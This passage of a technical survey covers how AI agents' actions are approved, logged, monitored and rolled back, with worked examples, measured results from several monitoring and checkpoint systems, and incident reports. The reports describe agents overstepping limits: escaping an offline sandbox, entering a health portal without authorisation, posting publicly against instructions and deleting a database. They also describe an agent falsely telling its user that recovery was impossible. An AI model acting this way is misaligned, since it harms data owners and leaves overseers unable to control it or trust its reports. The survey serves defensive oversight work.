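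The same method would work for plans. A shop could take sound refund plans and remove the policy lookup, change an order number or delete the limit on the amount, then mix the altered plans with normal ones. It should also count how many sound plans people refuse, because someone who refuses every plan would also catch every fault. The altered plans should be rare, since people probably look harder when they expect problems. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt, but half of all their requests were unsafe. The shop would also need a fair number of altered plans. If an approver caught 14 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would be about 46% to 88%.

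### One approval or twenty

For a task of 20 calls, the approver can judge one plan before the first call or answer 20 separate prompts. If the number of prompts tires people, approving plans has a clear advantage. Over a series of such tasks, an approver who sees every call passes 50 prompts during the third task, while one who sees only plans reaches that point during the 51st.

But a plan takes longer to read than a single prompt, and a fault can be hard to spot among 20 calls and their branches. The person approving the plan also decides without seeing the actual order total or the relevant policy clause. Someone approving each call could see these before the refund, if the prompt includes them, and could stop the agent partway when a result looks wrong, although this may leave the task half done.

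Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

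The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group that used them. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, which shows that a person who sets rules in advance may still approve the wrong actions later. The two arrangements differed in more than the number of prompts, so the experiment does not show that fewer prompts caused the worse result.

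A single approval is probably the better choice for a short plan with few unknown values, because a person can read all of it. It makes much less sense for plans like the 213-line computer-use programs described earlier, which few people would read closely.

### Are results easier to judge than plans?

GoEX argued for letting an agent act first because people can judge a result more easily than the code that produces it. *Plan-Then-Execute* allows a rough check of this claim, although the study was not designed to test it. In the group that could change nothing, 11% of people distrusted the faulty currency plan, but 48% distrusted the outcome after the agent had carried out only one of the two transactions. The missing transaction was apparently easier to notice in the result than in the plan.

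The travel task showed the opposite pattern. In the same group, 81% correctly trusted the plan, but only 37% judged the outcome correctly, because many accepted an itinerary that did not meet the request. They had to check the itinerary against a long list of requirements to notice the error. In both tasks, the comparison between plan and outcome judgments is imperfect because everyone saw the plan before the result.

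*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people were dissatisfied with confirming an agent's work only at the end. In an experiment with 48 participants, confirming at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% preferred it. This supports checking results before later steps depend on them, but the study did not compare checking results with checking a plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people look for errors in a record of an agent's actions. One design helped people find errors faster, but Hossain and colleagues point out that it also made them more confident when they were wrong.

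People can get used to approving finished work too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. The changes did not get smaller, and the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. This looks like habituation, but the study did not plant faulty code, so some of the increase in approvals could reflect justified trust.

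A direct test of GoEX's claim would show one group a faulty plan and another group the result of running it, then count how many people in each group noticed the fault. It would need to include both faults in the plan's structure and faults that depend on what the calls return, because the currency and travel tasks suggest that whether the claim holds depends on the kind of fault.

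## Logging and detecting problems while the agent runs freely

When an agent chains its tool calls freely, there is no approved plan to compare its actions with, so people have to rely on the log to find and reverse mistakes. The log must be detailed enough for them to do both, and monitoring must flag a mistake while it can still be reversed.

### What the log has to contain

Suppose the refund agent handles order 4417, a clearance lamp that the policy excludes, and refunds it anyway. A log that supports a later rollback might look like this (all details are invented):

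| Call and arguments | Result | Value before the call | Key | Inputs from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `read_order(4417)` | Clearance lamp, 80 dollars, pending, shipment S92 | – | R31-1 | Customer's message |
| 2. `read_refund_policy()` | Policy text, version 12 | – | R31-2 | – |
| 3. `cancel_shipment(S92)` | Cancelled | Pending, collection Tuesday 10:00 | R31-3 | 1, 2 |
| 4. `refund(80, card on order)` | Paid, refund F77 | Nothing refunded | R31-4 | 1, 2 |
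| 5. `email(customer, confirmation)` | Accepted by mail server | – | R31-5 | 1, 4 |

The logged arguments and results show what happened. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that records structured events and a replayable trace of each run. One of the threats it lists is a failure where nobody can tell which tool call caused it. The shop also needs the results for the reversal, because it has to give the payment service the number F77 to identify the refund.

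That is enough to find the faulty call, but a rollback also needs the earlier value. For example, the result "cancelled" does not show which collection slot to book again. The runtime has to read the old value before making the call, which some outside services don't allow. It should also log the new value. If the record no longer matches what the agent wrote, someone else has changed it since, and restoring the old value would erase their work.

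The key is the idempotency key described earlier, built here from the run and step numbers. The runtime should log the key before the call and add the result afterwards. If it logged only after the call and lost its connection to the payment service during it, the log would have no record of a refund that may have gone through. A key without a result shows that someone needs to check the refund's status with the payment service before doing anything else.

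The last column limits how much the shop has to undo. If call 2 returned an outdated policy, calls 3, 4 and 5 are all suspect, because 3 and 4 depended on call 2 directly and 5 depended on call 4. A change that didn't depend on call 2, such as updating the customer's phone number on request, could stay.

Under free chaining, the runtime cannot fill in this column with certainty, because the model has every earlier result in its context. The runtime can match values, for example by finding the 80 from call 4 in the result of call 1. But matching would miss the policy, which affected the decision to refund without supplying any value. A cautious runtime would assume that each call depended on everything the agent had read so far, which makes rollbacks larger than necessary.

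The log also has to be out of the agent's reach, since an agent that deletes the wrong files could delete the log with them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* calls for tamper-evident records, which reveal any later change. The shop may want to mask customers' addresses in the log for privacy, but if the agent overwrites an address, the shop cannot restore it from a masked entry.

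### Rules, model judges and outcome checks

A monitor can apply fixed rules to the calls, have a language model evaluate the log, or check the resulting state. The methods differ in which of the refund agent's mistakes they can find.

| Method | Agent skips the policy lookup | Agent misreads the clearance clause | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Found from the order of the calls | Found only if some tool reports whether the item is excluded | Before the refund |
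| Model judge | Found if the judge notices the gap | Found if the judge has the order and the policy and reads them correctly | Before the refund, if the agent waits for the judge |
| Outcome check | Found only if the refund turns out to be wrong | Found if the order record marks clearance items | After the refund |

Fixed rules are fast and predictable, but they catch only problems that someone foresaw. A model judge can catch a mistake that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can misread the same clause the agent did. Anthropic's auto mode, the model judge described in the previous section, also missed some real cases.

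An outcome check depends on choosing the right outcome. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a mistake OpenAI found when it reviewed alerts about agents reaching outside services. In some cases, the company had assumed that an agent had not reached these services because it failed to get the information it wanted, but its requests had reached them. Checking for outgoing requests would have detected this.

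### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define a small language for fixed rules, which He and colleagues later used as a baseline for Soteria. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. Bob is usually the user's son, but he could also be a new colleague, so a rule makes the agent ask before sending money to anyone outside the family. A rule for the refund agent could look like this:

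```
rule @refund_needs_policy
trigger
    refund
check
    !policy_was_read
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

AgentSpec applies it in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a refund, and AgentSpec intercepts the proposal before the tool runs.
2. AgentSpec finds every rule with a matching trigger and evaluates its conditions. Each condition is a short program that receives the user's request and the steps so far. The exclamation mark means "not", so this condition is true if the agent has not read the policy.
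3. If all of a rule's conditions are true, AgentSpec carries out the response. Here it asks the user. It can also stop the run, take a fixed action or make the model re-examine its own step.
4. If no rule applies, the refund goes ahead.

An AgentSpec rule that triggers on a call can block that call, so AgentSpec is a per-call gate as well as a monitor. Rules can also trigger when the state changes or the task ends, but then they can only respond to what has already happened.

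Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. Their results by category add up to 422 attempts to run a program, of which hand-written rules flagged 333, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which matches the totals if one excludes two categories in which the agent wrote code without the fault the instructions asked for. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless, even though every instruction was meant to be risky.

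In simulated household tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous action, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks being tested, so these results show that the rules work for known hazards but are weaker evidence of how well they would work for hazards that nobody has described.

OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the coding and household scenarios. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining scenarios. In the household scenarios, the rules caught only 71% of the dangerous actions, though 96% of the actions they flagged were dangerous. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the system files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule against harmful pouring that banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

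Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole run. Asking a user or a second model takes much longer than evaluating the conditions.

### ProbGuard

An AgentSpec rule on refunds does nothing until the agent proposes a refund. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, try to raise the alarm earlier by using past runs to estimate where the current one is heading. In their example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard works as follows:

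1. An expert lists the conditions that matter, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and marks the unsafe combinations. Each combination is a state.
2. ProbGuard records past runs and counts how often each state follows another. If a run moved from state *i* to state *j* in *n*ᵢⱼ of the *n*ᵢ times it left or stayed in state *i*, and *k*ᵢ moves are possible from there, the estimated probability is (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1)/(*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ). The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because nobody has seen it yet.
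3. From these estimates, a program calculates the probability that a run in each state will never become unsafe.
4. During a live run, ProbGuard intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ. If it is 0.86 when the robot is about to leave the kitchen, for instance, a threshold of 0.9 triggers an alarm.

The intervention can either end the run or add a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction, and the agent then decides what to do.

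A refund version with assumed figures shows how the threshold affects the alarm. Suppose that after reading the order, the agent reads the policy in 90% of runs, all of which end safely. In the other 10%, it cancels the shipment first, then reads the policy in 20% of those cases and issues an unchecked refund in the other 80%. The probability of staying safe is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 after the agent reads the order, and 0.2 after it cancels without reading the policy. With θ = 0.9, the alarm comes after the cancellation but before the refund. With θ = 0.95, it comes before the cancellation, but in every run, including the 92% that would have stayed safe.

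The researchers found a similar trade-off when they tested ProbGuard on driving software in a simulator. ProbGuard can monitor this software, which does not use a language model, because it needs only a record of the software's states. At θ = 0.3, there were no false alarms on safe runs from six scenarios. The false-alarm rate was 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7.

ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven unsafe scenarios. At θ = 0.3, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds and was under one second in three scenarios. The calculation takes about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest warning would come too late. The longest average warning time, 38.66 seconds, required θ = 0.7, at which every safe run also set off an alarm.

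In household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, the results were:

| Response to an alarm | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| End the run, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| End the run, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| End the run, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| End the run, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Warning the agent led to half as much unsafe behaviour as ending the run at θ = 0.3, with almost the same completion rate. However, a warning only helps if the agent acts on it, and other models may respond differently.

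The probabilities are also rough, because the researchers learned each model from 30 runs. By their analysis, an estimate within 0.1 of the true value at 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving. For the household tasks, a stronger version of the guarantee would take 530 to about 100,000 runs. Even with enough runs, ProbGuard can only use the conditions that the expert listed. If none of them covers clearance goods, ProbGuard assigns the same state to an agent that misread the policy as to one that read it correctly.

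### Waiting for the monitor or running alongside it

Whether a monitor can block a call depends on when it judges the call and what it may do about it.

| Monitor | Can it block a call? |
|---|---|
| AgentSpec rule that triggers on a call | Yes |
| AgentSpec rule that triggers after a change or at the end | No, but it can stop the run or take a corrective action |
| ProbGuard, ending the run | Yes, it prevents all later calls |
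| ProbGuard, warning the agent | No, the agent decides |
| Model judge | Only if the agent waits for its answer |
| Outcome check | No, it reports an effect that already exists |

If the agent waits for the monitor before every call, no further call can run before the monitor raises the alarm, but each check lengthens the task. If a model judge takes an assumed two seconds per check, a 20-call task takes 40 seconds longer. AgentSpec's rules would add well under a tenth of a second.

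A monitor that runs alongside the agent doesn't slow the agent down, but the agent keeps working while the monitor checks each call. If a check takes two seconds and the agent makes one call per second, about two more calls will have started by the time the monitor raises an alarm. This delay is fine for calls that only read data, but if the monitor checks an email after the agent has sent it, it can only report the email.

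### Detection delay

Suppose a share *r* of an agent's calls is reversible, and *k* more calls run between a harmful call and the alarm. If each call's reversibility is independent of the others, the chance that the system can undo all *k* of them is

*r*^*k*.

For *r* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, this is 0.59. The harmful call must also be reversible, which lowers the chance of a complete rollback to 0.9⁶, or 0.53.

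| Share of calls that are reversible (assumed) | 1 call late | 5 calls late | 20 calls late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.17 | below 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

For a 90% chance of undoing all the later calls, the alarm can come at most one call late when *r* = 0.9, but ten calls late when *r* = 0.99. Making a few more tools reversible can therefore help as much as making the monitor much faster.

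Calls are rarely independent in practice, because agents often read and edit first and send things at the end. In a run of 20 calls where only the last two are irreversible, *r* is still 0.9. If the harmful call is equally likely to be any of the first 15 and the alarm comes five calls later, the system can undo all five in 13 cases out of 15, or 87%. The formula underestimates the chance of a full rollback for mistakes made early in such a run and overestimates it for late ones. In the refund task, the harmful cancellation is the third call, and an alarm two calls later always comes after the email.

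#### Measured delays

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Mediafax, citing the company's account, reports that the monitoring system detected the access after about 15 minutes and that a human reviewer began looking at it three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and that someone took more than two hours to stop it by hand.

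Most of that delay came after the alarm, so *k* should count every call that runs until the agent stops. If an agent makes one call every ten seconds (an assumed rate), it makes 90 calls in 15 minutes and 900 in two and a half hours. At *r* = 0.99, the chance of undoing every call falls from 40% to about 0.01%. Testing the stop mechanism is therefore as important as testing the alarm when a monitor runs alongside the agent.

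Detection can take far longer when nothing raises an alarm. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal and opened some private files. OpenAI found this on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. According to the Australian authorities, the agent did not access any individual's personal data. A rollback could not have undone the agent's reading of the files. OpenAI could find the incident only because it still had a record of what the agent had done, which would have been gone if it deleted logs after 30 days.

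OpenAI disclosed both incidents because something had gone wrong, so they show how long a delay can be, not how long it usually is.

### False alarms

A monitor that triggers rollbacks automatically will sometimes undo good work. Assume that an agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 1% are bad, and that the monitor detects 90% of the bad runs and raises a false alarm on 2% of the good ones. The results are:

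| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad runs | 90 correct rollbacks | 10 missed |
| 9,900 good runs | 198 mistaken rollbacks | 9,702 left alone |

Only 90 of the 288 rollbacks, or 31%, undo a bad run. Better detection would barely help, since catching all 100 bad runs would raise that share only to 34%. With detection unchanged, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the rollbacks to undo a bad run.

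The same monitor would look much better in a test where half the runs are bad. It would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be right. A developer needs to know the false-alarm rate on ordinary work and how often ordinary runs go wrong, and a test set full of attacks doesn't provide either.

Whether a false-alarm rate applies to calls or to runs also matters. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of calls will flag about 2% of good runs with 20 calls each, if its errors are independent. If it wrongly flags 2% of calls, it will flag about 33% of those runs, or nearly 3,300 of the 9,900 in the example.

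An alarm can trigger responses other than an immediate rollback. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* lists five: pausing the agent, passing the decision to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, changing the call's arguments, and deferring the call until some condition holds. A pause is the easiest to reverse. If a person looks at each paused run and recognises the good ones, the 198 false alarms cause delays and take up the person's attention, but no finished work is lost.

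### OpenAI's monitoring of whole action sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a system in which the company chose to pause the agent. OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it also posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but this did not undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

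OpenAI paused access to the model. Like Chen and colleagues, it argues that checking individual actions is not enough. Before restoring access, it made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model further, including on remembering its instructions during long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
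- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the model had done.

To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay, so we can't repeat the calculation above with its figures. The model also didn't always take the same actions in the replays, which makes the before-and-after comparison less exact.

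Some of the missed actions look more serious than "low severity" suggests. In one, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, it tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines and failed. Both had little effect, but either could do real damage if it succeeded. Severity ratings based on what happened would therefore understate how serious the missed actions were.

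OpenAI then restored limited internal access. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. That is encouraging, but the report covers only what OpenAI had noticed by then. The Australian portal incident had already happened when the company published this account, but was not found until three weeks later.

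## Restoring the earlier state after a problem is detected

When a monitor raises an alarm about the refund agent, the shop has to repair what the agent did. It needs rollback for the files, programs and databases that it controls, and compensation for the effects on the payment service and the courier:

1. Stop the agent. The runtime refuses new calls, and someone withdraws the agent's credentials and waits for calls already under way to finish or time out.
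2. Find the last good checkpoint, which is the latest one before the first harmful call. The latest one before the alarm may already contain the damage.
3. Restore files and running programs from that checkpoint.
4. Compensate the effects on outside services, usually starting with the most recent.
5. Correct the agent's own record of events, so that its conversation matches the new state.
6. Verify the result by reading the current state from every service involved.
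7. Resume the task or hand it to a person.

### Reversing the wrong refund

In the log shown earlier, the agent refunded 80 dollars for a clearance lamp that the policy excludes. Suppose again that the alarm comes after the fifth call. The cancellation was the first harmful call, so the last good checkpoint is the one after the agent read the policy. Restoring it returns the agent's conversation and any draft files to that point, but the shipment is still cancelled and the customer still has the money and the email.

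The shop then charges the card again and, if that succeeds, books a new delivery. This follows the usual reverse order and keeps the shop from sending out a lamp that nobody has paid for. The email, which was the agent's last call, is an exception. The shop should send the correction at the end because it has to tell the customer whether the charge and the delivery went through.

| Effect | Repair | What remains |
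|---|---|---|
| Cancelled shipment | Book a new delivery | The Tuesday slot may be gone, or someone else may have bought the lamp |
| Refund of 80 dollars | Charge the card again | The customer's statement shows both the refund and a new charge, or the bank refuses the charge |
| Email | Send a correction | The customer has a written promise of a refund |
| Agent's conversation | Return to the checkpoint and add a note | The agent may misread the clause again |

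The shop could also let the refund stand. It still has the lamp, so it loses only the sale, while a surprise charge could drive the customer away. Software can list the available compensations, but a person should decide whether to use them.

Restoring the checkpoint removes every trace of the refund from the agent's conversation, so without the note the agent may refund the lamp again. If the shop reverses the refund but leaves the conversation unchanged, the agent will act as if the refund still stands and may tell the customer so. The note should therefore list what the agent did, what the shop has reversed, what it could not reverse, and why the monitor raised the alarm.

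The agent is a poor source of advice on whether recovery is possible. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, whose tools build software from plain-language requests, deleted a database without permission while Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using it. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), the agent told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, but Replit's checkpoints restored it. A Replit spokesperson said that the agent had "hallucinated" its answer and that the company had since made it search Replit's documentation before answering. That makes a correct answer more likely, but the shop should still keep a written recovery procedure that staff can follow without the agent.

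### Saving files and running programs

A coding agent's workspace includes files on disk and running programs, such as a Python session with data loaded into memory. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that a system has to restore both together. Otherwise, a running program could be left holding data in memory from files that no longer exist on disk, or a restored program could continue with files that have changed since its checkpoint. Some coding agents reset their files with Git but have no checkpoint for the running program, so they can recover its state only by repeating every earlier action.

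The common ways of saving a checkpoint differ in what they cover and how long they take. Dong and colleagues estimated the ranges below, except for DeltaBox's times, which they measured.

| Method | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a folder | Files in the folder | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Version control (a separate Git working copy) | Files in the repository | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
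| Saving a Docker container's changes | Files in the container | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Disk snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | Files on the disk | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
| Machine snapshot (Firecracker) | Memory of a whole virtual machine | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
| Recording changes only (DeltaBox) | Files and program memory | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Copying a folder works almost anywhere, but it takes longer as the folder grows. Version control gives people a readable history of changes, which helps them find the last good version. A machine snapshot captures every running program, including any the designer forgot, but it needs a matching snapshot of the disk.

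Recording only the changes is fast because an agent changes little at each step. In the runs that Dong and colleagues examined, the average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the program's memory. DeltaBox uses this as follows:

1. After an action, while the agent waits for the model's next output, DeltaBox makes the current layer of file changes read-only and places an empty layer on top. Later changes go into the new layer.
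2. It duplicates the agent's process and freezes the duplicate. The two share memory until one of them changes it, so there is little to copy at first.
3. It also writes the process to disk in the background, in case it later has to remove the frozen duplicate to free memory.
4. For a rollback, it ends the current process, switches back to the saved file layers and starts a new process from the frozen duplicate.

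DeltaBox treats a checkpoint as usable only once both the files and the memory have been saved, so a crash halfway through cannot leave a checkpoint with new files and old memory.

### What checkpoints cost

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five other systems on recorded software repair tasks. The agent in these tasks explores several solutions and often backtracks, with about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores per run. The average times were:

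| System | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files and repeat earlier actions | 313 ms, once per run | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker snapshots that store only changes | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| Copy the files and save the process with CRIU, a Linux tool | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox, which saves whole virtual machines | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B, which also saves whole virtual machines | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
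| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

A DeltaBox restore took 9.29 ms when it had to use the copy on disk. Saving took 10.83 ms but did not delay the agent, because DeltaBox saved while the agent was waiting for the model. E2B and CubeSandbox spent 41.5% and 46.3% of their running time on saving and restoring, compared with 1–2% for DeltaBox. DeltaBox's developers ran the comparison, but small differences in set-up cannot explain a gap this large.

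Restore time matters a great deal to an agent that backtracks 28 times in a run, but very little to a shop that rolls back one run in 100 (an assumed rate), where a half-second wait for a rare repair is acceptable. Saving checkpoints, however, slows every run. At E2B's average, 20 checkpoints would add about 21 seconds. The shop can reduce this delay by saving only before calls that change something. In one run that Dong and colleagues analysed, 77% of the checkpoints followed commands that only read data. DeltaBox can skip these checkpoints and repeat the commands after a restore.

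DeltaBox is fast but saves less than a machine snapshot does. It does not save the operating system's kernel or files outside the task folder it manages, so undoing an agent's change to a system setting elsewhere would require a machine snapshot. It also cannot undo anything on a remote service.

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, tested the simplest method, copying the whole workspace before each command that might change it. Installing a Python package in a project folder of about 250 MB took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. The paper reports the extra 1.82 seconds as an overhead of 14.5%, but it is about 39% of 4.69 seconds. The added seconds are more useful than the percentage, because copying takes about as long before a short command as before a long one. If the time grows in proportion to the folder's size, a 10 GB workspace would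 add over a minute to each command that requires a copy.

Yan's sandbox blocked all 20 destructive commands in the test and restored the files after all 20 commands that failed. But it rolls back only when a command reports an error, and it deletes the saved copy if the command succeeds. If an agent successfully overwrites a file with the wrong contents and a monitor flags the problem three calls later, the sandbox no longer has a copy to restore.

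Anyone who relies on a monitor has to keep checkpoints for longer than the longest delay they expect before an alarm. The checkpoints also have to be stored where the agent can't access them, because the PocketOS deletion spread to the backups.

### Who writes the compensating action

No checkpoint on the shop's machines can reverse a bank transfer or a booking with another company. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the saga method described earlier, in which each step has its own compensation, to groups of agents. Their system records three kinds of information for this purpose:

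- the data that the task works on, such as the details of a trip
- each operation's inputs, outputs, reasoning and compensating action
- which operations depend on which others, and under what conditions.

The system can use the record of dependencies to choose which actions to compensate. If a flight booking fails, the system can cancel the hotel booked for the same trip and keep an unrelated booking.

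*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves more of the recovery into ordinary software. RAC logs each tool call before it runs and adds the result afterwards. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks a model for another tool that could do the same job. If neither works, RAC compensates every completed call, starting with the latest, and adds a report to the agent's context. This report serves as the note that the refund agent needs after a restore.

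RAC still needs information on which tool reverses which. The application's developer can specify this when setting up the agent, or the tool's developer can add it to the tool's description, for example by naming `cancel_flight` as the compensation for `book_flight`. If neither has done so, RAC queries a language model. It also has to find the right inputs for the reversing tool, such as the confirmation number that the airline returned, and it queries the model for these too if no one has specified them.

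When a model tries to reverse an action, it can choose the wrong tool or give the right tool the wrong arguments. It chooses tools by their names and descriptions, which often leave out side effects and conditions. To reverse a refund, it might choose the tool that charges a card but take the amount from a different order in the same conversation. To reverse a subscription renewal, it might cancel the subscription when it should have refunded the renewal and kept the subscription.

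In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked a model to improve an agent's set-up, such as its settings and tools, and to write an undo procedure for each change. Of the 478 changes that improved the set-up, 197 (41%) had an undo procedure that failed when the researchers tried it from a range of starting states. Even for a simple change, such as raising a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, an undo procedure that always restores 30 would fail if no limit had existed before, because it should then delete the setting.

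Many of these failures occurred because the model lacked a suitable undo operation, such as one that puts a list back in its old order. When Sah and colleagues added more operations and let the model revise its work up to four times, it repaired 180 of the 197 procedures. A shop can similarly give its agent a tool that reopens a cancelled shipment, so that the model does not have to improvise with other tools.

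When RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is risky. For the refund agent, it would treat the email like a lookup, and the report could make the rollback look complete. Perera and colleagues chose this default because raising an error for every tool without an inverse would disrupt harmless operations such as printing text. Designers can avoid the problem by sorting the tools in advance.

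Compensation can also fail. In RAC's published algorithm, the first failure ends the rollback and sends an error to the user, so the remaining compensations do not run. Stopping is sensible if they depend on the failed one, as the new delivery depends on the new charge. If they are independent, stopping leaves damage that the system could have repaired.

#### How well automatic compensation works

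Perera and colleagues tested RAC mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash and, in most tests, let a model identify the compensations. On the telecoms tasks in τ²-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, the agent could receive credit for passing a difficult case to a person. Counting these handoffs, both SagaLLM and RAC succeeded on nearly every task, but RAC fully completed 99% of them and SagaLLM only 2%. RAC used about 176,000 tokens per task, compared with 100,000 for SagaLLM.

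In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, with the third booking certain to fail, and then cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one, while an ordinary agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a more capable model, all the systems failed every run. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that automatic compensation can fail even with only two bookings to cancel.

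SagaLLM also undid work unnecessarily. Perera and colleagues counted 137 compensations in a planning task that the ordinary agents completed without any. When something unexpected happened, SagaLLM discarded its plan, compensated what it had done and started again. Some of this may be due to Perera and colleagues' repairs to the released SagaLLM code, which did not run.

All these tests start with a tool reporting a failure, but the wrong refund would not trigger such a report. RAC can also start a rollback when a user-defined check finds a mistake in the content of the agent's work, so a shop could connect its monitor to that check.

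### When other people have changed the data since

An hour after the wrong refund, an employee might correct the delivery address on order 4417. If the shop then restores its order database to the last good checkpoint, it fixes the order status but loses the new address and every order customers placed in that hour.

Sah and colleagues tested this problem in *EvoUndo* on 300 tasks. In each one, an agent changed part of its set-up and a second, legitimate change followed. The recovery had to undo the first change and keep the second. They compared three methods:

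| Method | Later change elsewhere | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot of everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values that the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run an undo procedure written by a model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The full snapshot scored zero because it always erased the second change. Saving only the affected values always worked when the second change was elsewhere, and the model's procedure never succeeded on a task where this method failed. Both methods did much worse when the two changes affected the same part. For example, if both changes add to one list, restoring the old list removes both additions.

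These results favour saving old values over asking a model to work out an undo later, at least when the system can read and restore those values directly. The experiment always met that condition because it kept all data in the program's own memory and used no outside services. A courier may not let the shop restore an old collection slot, so the shop would still need a compensating action.

The shop should restore individual fields in the order database from its log. If an order's status is still "cancelled", software can change it back to "pending". If a colleague has since changed it to "returned to supplier", a person needs to look at the order.

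### When a confirmation goes missing

Before the shop compensates a call, it has to know whether the call took effect. If the log contains a key for the refund but no result, a retry may pay the customer twice. Compensating without checking is no safer, because if the refund never went through and the shop charges the card to offset it, the customer will have paid 160 dollars for one lamp.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this situation by the same four researchers who wrote *EvoUndo*. It runs every task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault. This separates agents that cannot recover from agents that could not do the task in the first place. The recovery rate is *R*/*D*, where *D* is the number of pairs in which the normal run succeeds and *R* is the number of those in which the faulty run also succeeds.

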